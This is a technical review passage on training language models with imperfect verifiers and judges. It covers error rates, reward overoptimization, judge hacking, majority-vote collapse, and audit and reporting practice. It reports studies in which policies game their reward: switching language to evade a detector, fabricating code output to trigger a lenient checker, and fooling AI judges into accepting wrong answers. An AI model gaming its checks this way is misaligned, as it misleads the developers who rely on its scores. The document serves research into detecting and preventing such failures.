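If 30% of answers are right, a checker that accepts 15% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones gives an average reward of 0.39. After subtracting that average, a right answer gets 0.95 − 0.39 = 0.56 on average, compared with 0.70 from a perfect checker, and a wrong one gets 0.15 − 0.39 = −0.24, compared with −0.30. The signal is 80% as strong as intended but still favors right answers. This 80% is J, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones. If J were zero, the updates would have no consistent direction, and if it were negative, they would make wrong answers more likely.

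Dividing by the standard deviation changes the strength but not the direction. Rad and colleagues show that the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers becomes $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards with errors included. In the example, the errors raise $\sigma$ from 0.46 to 0.49, and the gap is 75% of what a perfect checker would give. If only 5% of answers were right, $\sigma$ would rise from 0.22 to 0.39 and the gap would be 44%. The same checker therefore slows learning more on hard prompts.

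For a policy that gives either a right or a wrong answer, the share of wrong answers, $p$, changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If J is positive, $p$ eventually falls to zero, however small J is. Rad and colleagues therefore conclude that random errors affect the speed of learning but not its final result, and estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps.

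Their formulas for late training are less reassuring. With a perfect checker, $p$ eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, but with any false negatives it falls only in proportion to $1/t$. Cutting the remaining errors to a hundredth would take ten times as long with a perfect checker and a hundred times as long with false negatives. When nearly every answer is right, a perfect checker's rewards hardly vary, so dividing by $\sigma$ magnifies the few remaining differences. False negatives limit this magnification because they keep $\sigma$ from shrinking.

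### How much random error training has tolerated

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding artificial errors to the reward while training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much accuracy is lost at different verifier error rates. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python tasks and tested it on 90 others. In a random share of the groups of 16 programs, they switched every test result from pass to fail or from fail to pass. The model's score, roughly the average share of tests passed, was 0.487 before training.

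| Groups reversed | J | Score late in training | Change from clean rewards, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 | −53.5 (too variable for a useful interval) |

The losses were small up to 30%, although the intervals include losses of up to about four points. The larger loss at 40% doesn't refute the theory, because a run of about 260 steps can't show whether the policy would have caught up later. According to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025) found little loss with 40% of labels flipped at random. The two results at 40% come from different tasks, so neither establishes 40%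 as a safe or unsafe level.

Most of the repeated runs in Plesner and colleagues' study used one model. Their Llama 3.1 8B runs show little about tolerance of reward errors, because that model's score fell from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505 even with clean rewards.

How the errors were grouped also mattered. Plesner and colleagues compared reversing the results of individual programs with reversing those of whole groups, both at a 10% rate. The final score for Qwen3 8B was 0.863 with individual reversals and 0.883 with group reversals. For GLM4 9B, the scores were 0.835 and 0.895. They ran the individual version only once or twice per model, but a calculation supports the result. In a group of 16 answers with one right answer, a perfect checker gives the right answer an advantage 4.13 higher than that of a wrong one. Reversing 10% of whole groups reduces the average gap to 3.30, while reversing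 10% of individual verdicts reduces it to 2.43, because most groups then contain at least one wrong answer that is marked right.

Real scorers' errors are rarely this random. A rule-based checker makes the same mistake every time it sees the same answer, so Zhu and Kang argue that experiments with random flips don't represent ordinary training. Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with AI judges that predicted the test results instead of running the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave rose. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct programs. They differed in several other ways, and each was used in only one run, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of error damaged training.

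### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues isolated the effects of systematic errors by adding them to a perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, always on new problems. Both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90% when trained with the perfect checker.

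| Planted error | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Random errors at a moderate rate | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common equation marker | Delay |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right number | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | Collapse |

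A delayed policy eventually reaches about the same accuracy as one trained with the perfect checker. A policy on a plateau improves but stops short of that level, and a collapsing policy loses accuracy.

The false negatives only delayed learning because the policy could avoid them. The checker rejected right answers written in English, which at first were almost all of the right answers. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Accuracy recovered in both cases, but the results would not have satisfied people who wanted answers in English. If a checker rejects every right answer to some kind of question, whatever its form, the policy cannot learn from those questions.

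With the closeness error, the checker accepted nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. At that point J was close to zero and rewards were equal within almost every group, so learning stopped. An audit before training would have found a much higher J.

The collapse is harder to reconcile with the formula. The "python" checker never rejected a right answer, so its J can't have been negative, yet accuracy fell almost to zero. Suppose 10% of the policy's answers contain Python code and are all wrong, while the other 90% reason in words and are right 22% of the time. The checker accepts all the right answers and 12% of the wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.88. But the code answers earn 1 each, while the others average only 0.22. Subtracting the group mean leaves the code answers with +0.70 and the others with an average of −0.08. The policy can write code in response to any prompt, so training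 strengthens that habit and weakens the reasoning that produced the right answers. In the experiment, the policy wrote Python-like code and then made up the code's output.

### What decides the outcome

"Certainly" did less harm because the policy could write it and then reason as usual. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage. They calculate each answer's advantage using a perfect checker, then average over the answers that contain the trigger. In a group of eight answers with four right, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If four of the eight contain the trigger and only one of those is right, the trigger's conditional advantage is (1 − 3)/4, or −0.5.

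They then trained OLMo with many different three-token phrases as triggers, one run for each.

| How common the trigger is at the start | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Plateau | Collapse |
| Rare | The trigger spreads, then a plateau | The trigger fades, with little effect |

The outcome therefore depends on how often the policy already produces the trigger and whether the trigger accompanies right answers. With Wang and colleagues' planted biases, the policy likewise generally exploited features sooner if they had been more common in good answers. However, all the candidate phrases, even the rare ones, appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about a trigger that appears once in 10,000 answers but is rewarded every time.

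Lowering a checker's error rate can even make training results worse. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong numbers that the checker accepted by allowing errors in only one direction. The trained models ended up less accurate than with the full range, especially OLMo. If the right answer is 100 and the checker accepts anything from 100 to 110, a policy whose answers are often slightly off earns more reward when they center on 105 than on 100. With a range from 90 to 110, moving the center away from 100 would not increase the reward.

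All these results come from one arithmetic task and faults the researchers designed. On real tasks, triggers may be harder for a policy to reach. In the leaky-test experiment, for example, the policy showed no sign of learning to exploit the tests.

### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang's results seem to contradict those suggesting that training tolerates reward errors. They removed the correct answers from a set of supposedly wrong labels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than it did when trained on clean labels, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another mathematics competition. With several attempts per problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model.

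The wrong labels were the model's own earlier answers, so it could easily produce them again. Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, and a policy gives that answer 40% of the time, answers 10 another 30% of the time, and gives other numbers the rest of the time. If the answer key lists 10, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so J for that question is −0.5. A random flip rate of 40% leaves J at +0.2 on every question, and those errors tend to cancel out as training continues, whereas the wrong key makes the same error every time.

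An average over questions can hide this. If a fifth of the questions have keys like that one and the rest have perfect keys, the average J is 0.70, but training teaches the policy wrong answers to that fifth. The training reward doesn't reveal the problem either, since it was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with clean ones.

At lower error rates, the studies agree more than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong. But real datasets can contain many more mistakes. They corrected 62% of a sample from BIRD, the database-query dataset. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on BIRD's original labels than when trained on the corrected ones.

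J doesn't explain all the damage. Training on randomly chosen labels left the policy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model, even though hardly any answer would match such a label and J should be close to zero. The drop may have occurred because the rare matches had a large effect. In a group of 16, a single accepted answer gets an advantage of +3.87.

### Correcting the update with measured error rates

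If an audit has measured $a$ and $b$, a developer can try to remove their effect from the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces the reward $r$ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

For the earlier checker, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.85/0.80 = 1.06 and a rejected one gets −0.15/0.80 = −0.19. Right answers then average 0.95 × 1.06 − 0.05 × 0.19 = 1, and wrong answers average 0, as intended.

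GRPO's normalization would cancel this shift and rescaling, so Cai and colleagues use the corrected values in the update without normalizing them.

The forward correction needs only $b$. It gives each accepted answer a weight of $b$ and each rejected answer a weight of $b-1$, here 0.05 and −0.95. Right answers then get an average weight of zero and wrong ones an average of −0.80, so training works by making wrong answers less likely. To estimate $b$ during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. If the checker accepts 300 answers and rejects 200, and the model overturns 5 of 50 sampled rejections, about 20 of the 200 rejections were mistaken and $b$ is about 20/(300 + 20), or 6%.

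With a rule-based checker, the forward correction raised average scores on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points for four models. It's unclear how much of this gain came from removing errors, because random errors leave the average direction of the update unchanged, and Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively changing the learning rate. Accepting the answers whose rejections the small model had overturned instead gave lower average scores than the uncorrected checker for three of the four models. A fair test would compare the correction with uncorrected training at several learning rates.

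Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on the answer's format. The false-negative rate was 5% for some formats and 45% for others, and the false-positive rate was 20% for both groups. J was positive for every format, yet uncorrected training lowered the average score from 20.3 to 17.6. Training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9, which suggests that they can help even when error rates aren't constant, as they assume.

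The corrections failed on wrong labels. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true error rate on data with half the labels wrong, and it brought no consistent improvement over ordinary GRPO. On the original BIRD labels, it left models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on corrected labels. A correction based on one average error rate can't reverse the signal on the particular questions where J is negative. The corrections also can't track an exploitable error unless someone keeps measuring the error rates. The backward correction divides by J, so the corrected rewards become very large as J approaches zero.

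### Occasional steps with a trusted checker

If a trusted checker costs too much to run at every step, a developer can use it for some of them. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker on every tenth step, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. The run that had collapsed still collapsed, only slightly more slowly, and preventing this required the perfect checker on every second step.

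In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so the policy learned only from the steps scored by the trusted checker. A developer who uses this method should expect slower training and will need a separate final grader, because the trusted checker is now part of the reward.

### Sorting the errors from an audit

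Scoring the same outputs several times separates random errors from systematic ones, which usually recur. The auditor can then group the systematic errors by question and by features of the answer, and calculate J for each group. A group with a J of zero or less needs repair, even if the overall J is high.

For each feature that seems to cause false positives, the auditor should measure how common it is in the policy's answers and use trusted labels to estimate its conditional advantage. The estimate requires a fairly large sample. A phrase that appears in 5% of 1,000 labelled answers gives only 50 examples, so the estimate could be off by about 0.28 either way.

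| Type of error | What the audit finds | Likely effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with J clearly above zero | Verdicts on the same output vary, and error rates are similar for all kinds of answer | Slower learning, especially on hard prompts | Train for longer, or average several verdicts |
| False negatives that the policy can avoid | Rejected right answers share a format or notation | Delay, and possibly an unwanted change of style | Fix the checker, or specify the format in the prompt |
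| False negatives that the policy can't avoid | Every right answer to some questions fails | No learning on those questions | Repair the checker or key, or remove the questions |
| Wrong keys that match the policy's mistakes | J is negative on particular questions, and the policy often gives the wrong answer in the key | The policy learns wrong answers while its reward rises | Correct or remove the labels |
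| False positives with a trigger that accompanies right answers | Positive conditional advantage | Plateau | Remove the trigger's effect, or use a trusted checker on some steps |
| False positives with a common trigger that accompanies wrong answers | Negative conditional advantage | Collapse | Fix the scorer before training |
| False positives with a rare trigger that accompanies wrong answers | Few examples and negative conditional advantage | Often little, but uncertain for very rare triggers | Fix the scorer if possible, and test again after a trial run |

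## Checking the reward while the model trains, and what to report

An audit done before training measures a scorer's errors on the policy's outputs at that time. Training then moves the policy towards outputs the scorer overrates, including some that were too rare to appear in the audit's sample. The measured error rates can therefore be out of date within a few dozen training steps, even if the scorer hasn't changed.

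### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this effect in detail. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used the scores of a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model, by best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold reward.

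They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the initial policy. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. For best-of-N it is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

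where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. The first term is what optimization gains, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.25 for $\beta$, best-of-N gives:

| N | KL divergence | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
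| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

The gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-N and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The small reward model's score keeps rising past the peak, so a plot of the training reward does not show it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to an N of 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to an N of 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula does not hold near the start of training, where it implies an infinite slope.

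Random noise in the reward can't explain the decline. If a reward is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, then on average each extra point of reward brings half a point of gold reward, and the gold reward never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true beyond some length.

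Larger reward models and more preference data gave better results. Penalizing KL divergence had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier, though this may depend on the training settings. PPO used far more KL than best-of-N for the same gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't be carried over to the other.

Later work has mostly confirmed the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in win rates.

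Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe cleanly. In their model, where gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the initial policy can't raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 to the useful KL divergence, an increase that corresponds to about ten times as many candidates in best-of-N.

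Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted, but for the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. They used best-of-N and reweighted sampled answers, but did not train a policy.

### Error rates that change with the policy

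The gold reward shows when optimization starts to do harm, but not how often the scorer is wrong. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems and then judged one another's solutions without an answer key. Wrong answers from stronger models were harder for the judges to detect and, as noted earlier, the share that one judge rejected fell from 68% to 17%.

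Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers from both models, and the weak model is right 30% of the time and the strong one 80%. J falls from 0.58 to 0.07, so the judge has almost stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But precision rises from 55% to 81% because the strong model writes fewer wrong answers, so an auditor who read only accepted answers would think the judge had improved.

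A better judge may not help much at that point. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes filtered solutions no better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B when the generators were strong.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tracked one model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, as it trained with the majority-vote reward. At first the model did as well as one trained on true answers. The reward then kept rising while accuracy on three mathematics competitions fell. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

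The rewards can get worse even if the majority answer never changes. Say that 20% of the policy's answers to a question are 10, which is wrong, 10% are 12, which is right, and the other 70% are scattered over other numbers. The vote picks 10. The reward is wrong for the 20% it accepts and the 10% it should have accepted, but right for the scattered 70%. Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy after one round would raise the majority's share from $p$ to

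$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta$ at 1, four such rounds would raise the share from 20% to 40%, 65%, 83% and then 93%, though real updates move only part of the way. By the end, nearly every reward on this question is wrong and the average reward is close to its maximum. This may be why an early audit of majority-vote rewards looks reassuring. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

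In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tuning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

The reward from a checker can diverge from the intended reward too. In a logic study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the policy learned to list the labels that the checker tested instead of finding the rule behind them, and the training reward and true reward began to diverge at about step 250. This isn't inevitable, because in the leaky-test experiment the share of rewarded programs that were false positives stayed level.

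### What sets the pace of judge hacking

A policy hacks a judge when it learns to get more wrong answers accepted. The speed of hacking may depend on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's, or on the judge alone. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) compared these two theories by training two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The policies solved school mathematics problems, and the judges saw each solution but no answer key. Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four runs of each.

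Wang set each judge's threshold before training so that it accepted 80% of right answers, then tracked its false-positive rate (FPR). The fooled fraction is

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

where $\text{FPR}_0$ is the rate before training. It is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. The capability gap is the log-odds of the judge's area under the ROC curve minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. The table shows two pairs of combinations that Wang had chosen in advance.

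| Policy and judge | Area under ROC curve | Capability gap | Step at which $h$ reached 0.5 | $h$ in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, Qwen 3B judge | 0.84 | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B policy, Qwen 7B judge | 0.87 | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B policy, Qwen 1.5B judge | 0.74 | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B policy, Qwen 3B judge | 0.81 | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

The 1.5B policy took 3.5 times as long to fool the 7B judge as the 0.5B policy took to fool the 3B judge. If the gap between policy and judge determined how soon the judge was fooled, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge. The other pair also contradicts the gap theory.

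The evidence for the judge theory is weaker across all 12 combinations. The final fooled fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's area under the curve and −0.30 with the gap, but 12 combinations are too few to distinguish the two correlations statistically. Judge size alone was a poor predictor of the fooled fraction across model families. Judges with seven or eight billion parameters ended with fooled fractions of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo) against the 0.5B policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, so the study provides little evidence about weak judges of strong policies, which is the case that matters most for future training.

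Wang's results also differ from the overoptimization curves in showing no clear initial gain. Average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any combination. The same training with true answers as the reward raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges explain that policy's lack of progress. The 0.5B policy gained little even with true answers as the reward, but its accuracy didn't collapse as it did with the weakest judges, where it fell from 33% to 9% (Qwen) and to 2% (OLMo).

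These results come from small models on one task. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Wang's direction, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

### Before the run

A best-of-N test takes little compute and shows how moderate optimization changes the outputs. The auditor samples several hundred answers to each prompt and scores them with both the reward and the reference. One set of samples is enough to estimate the result for every smaller N. Suppose four answers, in order from lowest to highest reward, are wrong, right, right and wrong. A single random answer is right 50% of the time. The answer with the higher reward is right in three of the six possible pairs, so best-of-2 also gives 50%. Best-of-3 gives 25% and best-of-4 gives zero. If the average reference score over many prompts falls like this as N grows, the reward needs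 repair before training.

A good result is weaker evidence, because best-of-N can only choose among answers the initial policy produces. If an exploit appears once in 10,000 answers, it will turn up for only about 5% of prompts at an N of 500, and the average score will barely change. Training could still reinforce the exploit until the policy uses it on every prompt. The auditor should read the winning answers as well as check their average score.

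The training reward at which the reference score peaks in best-of-N sampling is a rough guide to where the reference score will peak during training. It is a better guide than N, which doesn't translate into a number of training steps. Gao and colleagues found that the relation between proxy and gold reward was similar for best-of-N and PPO, although PPO had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first and then reached a higher peak in gold reward.

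The developer should also write down a stopping rule before the run, specifying the reference, the prompts, the interval between checks and how large a fall should stop the run. Otherwise the developer may be tempted to explain away a bad result while the training reward is rising.

### During the run

The main plot should show the training reward and a held-out reference score for the same outputs on a fixed set of prompts. A widening gap between them doesn't by itself show harm, because noise in the reward would also produce one. A falling reference score is a stronger warning, but with 200 prompts and half the answers right, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a three-point fall could easily be chance. The reference score can also stay high because the policy has learned to exploit the reference's errors.

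The plot should include both randomly sampled outputs and outputs generated by always choosing the most likely next token, because training can change their accuracy by different amounts. Under the Qwen 3B judge, Wang's 1.5B policy became 23 points more accurate within 50 steps when it sampled its answers at random. When it always chose the most likely token, the gain was only 3.5 points, with an interval that included zero. Training had mostly made the random samples more like the answers the policy already favoured. The same thing happened with true rewards, so a rise in sampled accuracy doesn't prove either learning or exploitation.

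The auditor should label a fresh sample at fixed intervals and measure the false-positive rate again. Wang evaluated the policies every five steps up to step 50 and every ten steps after that. Most of the judges had a fooled fraction above one half by step 50, so checking every 100 steps would have been too late.

A judge's false-positive rate can rise because the policy has improved. Suppose 1,000 answers include 400 obvious mistakes, of which the judge accepts 10%, and 100 subtle ones, of which it accepts 80%. The false-positive rate is 120/500, or 24%. If the policy stops making the obvious mistakes, the rate rises to 80%, although the number of wrong answers that earn a reward falls from 120 to 80. The auditor should report both the rate and the number of wrong answers rewarded. As the policy improves, the auditor also has to label more answers to find enough wrong ones to measure the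 rate.

Reading the highest-scoring outputs can reveal exploits that nobody thought to count, but readers should check the work rather than skim it. In one answer that the Qwen 7B judge accepted, Wang's policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The style of the answer gives no sign of the mistake. Readers should also compare the top outputs with a random sample and with outputs from the start of training to see what has changed.

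Length and repetition are worth plotting because they take almost no effort to measure. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, rewarding the probability of a whole answer led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy (how little the policy's next-word choices vary) led to repetition. Entropy is hard to interpret because it fell both during the early gains of majority-vote training and during the collapse. Gupta and Joshi advise against using it as a sign of healthy training.

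### When to stop

Stopping the run whenever the reference score falls two standard errors below its best value so far can stop a run that hasn't got worse. Even if the policy hasn't changed, the best of 25 independent checks will be about two standard errors above the true score by luck. A safer rule is to pause after two low checks in a row, then compare the current and best checkpoints on a larger set of new prompts. If the current checkpoint still scores lower, the developer returns to the better one. The final evaluation needs another set of prompts, because choosing a checkpoint by its score on one set makes that score too high.

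A rule based only on false positives could stop training too early. In 33 of 42 runs, Wang's policies reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 before their sampled accuracy peaked, though much of the later rise in accuracy probably came from less varied sampling. A limit on KL divergence can work as a stopping rule if an earlier run with the same method, reward model and settings showed where the peak was.

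After stopping training, the developer can collect new preferences on the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula of Gao and colleagues predicts an extra gold reward of $\beta d \log k$. With $\alpha$ at 1, $\beta$ at 0.25 and $d$ at 4, four stages would raise the gain from 2.6 to 4.0. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same at every stage, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The developer can also run a trusted checker on some steps.

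### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for research papers. The table gives its main items and the problems that each could expose.

| Subject | What to report | Problem it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | Name, version, settings, kinds of answer covered, output limit, and the final grader separately | Results that depend on how the scorer was set up |
| Scorer errors | False-positive and false-negative rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or systematic; attempts to fool any judge; invalid verdicts | Drift and exploitable errors |
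| Training | A trusted score beside the training reward; the best and final checkpoints; success in one attempt and in several; variation between seeds | Overoptimization, lost abilities and lucky runs |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; random and format rewards; tests newer than the model; results by problem and category | Gains that the reward did not cause |
| Rewards without labels | Accuracy of the rewards themselves, not only of the majority answers | Growing agreement on wrong answers |
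| Data | Audited answer keys; solutions from other models filtered by true reward; released verdicts and code | Wrong keys and inherited exploits |

The last row matters because a policy can learn an exploit before reinforcement learning begins. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, six models were first trained on another model's solutions, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

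Reporting the whole series of checks would be better than reporting only those at the start and end, which can miss what happened in between. A developer who releases the best checkpoint also needs to know the scorer's error rates at that checkpoint.

Yang and colleagues set out the minimum evidence differently, according to how much of the training process people still supply. For the reward, they ask for:

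| How training gets its rewards and tasks | Minimum evidence about the reward |
|---|---|
| People judge each output | Quality, agreement and coverage of the labels |
| A reusable scorer applies human criteria | Accuracy, calibration, robustness and bias on separate data |
| Rewards need no human evaluation | Tests suited to the source, such as whether a majority vote is fragile or a checker valid |
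| The system also generates its own tasks | Agreement with an independent verifier, a program that runs the output, or occasional human audits |
| Policy, rewards and tasks all change together | Drift between the internal reward and an independent evaluation |

This list covers human labels and self-generated tasks, which the protocol mostly leaves out, but not which error rates to publish or when to measure them. A developer could use the list to choose the audit and the protocol to report the results.

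Readers can apply the same checklist to a system card, the document in which an AI developer describes a new model and its tests. Benchmark scores and safety results fill only the evaluation row, not the rows on the scorer and its errors. In its 2025 account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI named the new reward signal and described its suspected effect on the main one, which fills part of the scorer row. To check that explanation, an outsider would also need to know how often each signal favoured flattering answers before and after the update. A developer could publish these rates without releasing the reward model or its training data.

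## When the reference can be fooled too

If the reward and the reference both accept a wrong output, an audit counts it as agreement. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers, of which 300 are right, and both the reward and the reference accept all the right answers and the same 70 wrong ones. The audit shows perfect agreement and a false-positive rate of zero, although the real rate is 10% (70 of the 700 wrong answers). Training then makes answers like those 70 more common because they earn a reward, and the audit will still show perfect agreement even if they grow to half of the policy's output.

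### Approval without accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a judge's approval can diverge from accuracy. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions and judged them itself, without an answer key. Training then made the answers the model had accepted more likely relative to those it had rejected. Zhou tested the model on 1,319 other questions, using an answer key that played no part in the judging or the training.

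With the judge as the reward, its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, approval hardly changed and accuracy rose by about three percentage points. The inflated approval therefore came from using the judge as the reward, not from the training method.

Zhou then gave the same answers to judges that had taken no part in the training.

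| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | J, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65%, 91% | 0.31, 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57%, 77% | 0.38, 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48%, 57% | 0.27, 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76%, 92% | 0.21, 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, if all three accept | 44%, 55% | 0.31, 0.09 |

All the judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, in Llama's case partly because it accepted fewer right answers (65% instead of 75%). After training, the three-judge panel unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have unanimously accepted about 497, so the panel failed mostly because each judge had a high error rate, and less because their votes were correlated.

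Even with the panel as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which Zhou had kept out of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

The size of the gap owes much to the set-up. If a share $b$ of answers is right, the approval rate exceeds accuracy by

$$(1-b)\cdot\text{FPR} - b\cdot\text{FNR}$$

where FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. The gap therefore can't exceed $1-b$, the share of wrong answers. Zhou kept that share near 80% by making the policy answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. When the policy could reason at length, it was right about 84% of the time before training, and the gap after training was only 9 points. Inflation isn't certain even when there is room for it. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, it appeared in three of five runs.

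### Making the judge answer first

The same judge accepted only 1.2% of these wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout. When Zhou instead told it to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful, it still accepted 72%. Zhou concludes that seeing a finished answer had biased the judge's own calculation towards that answer.

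A judge that solves each problem independently and accepts only answers that match its own can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on the problems the policy got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it could reason, which puts the limit at about 7%. In another set of runs, Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer and rewarded the policy when the two answers matched. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

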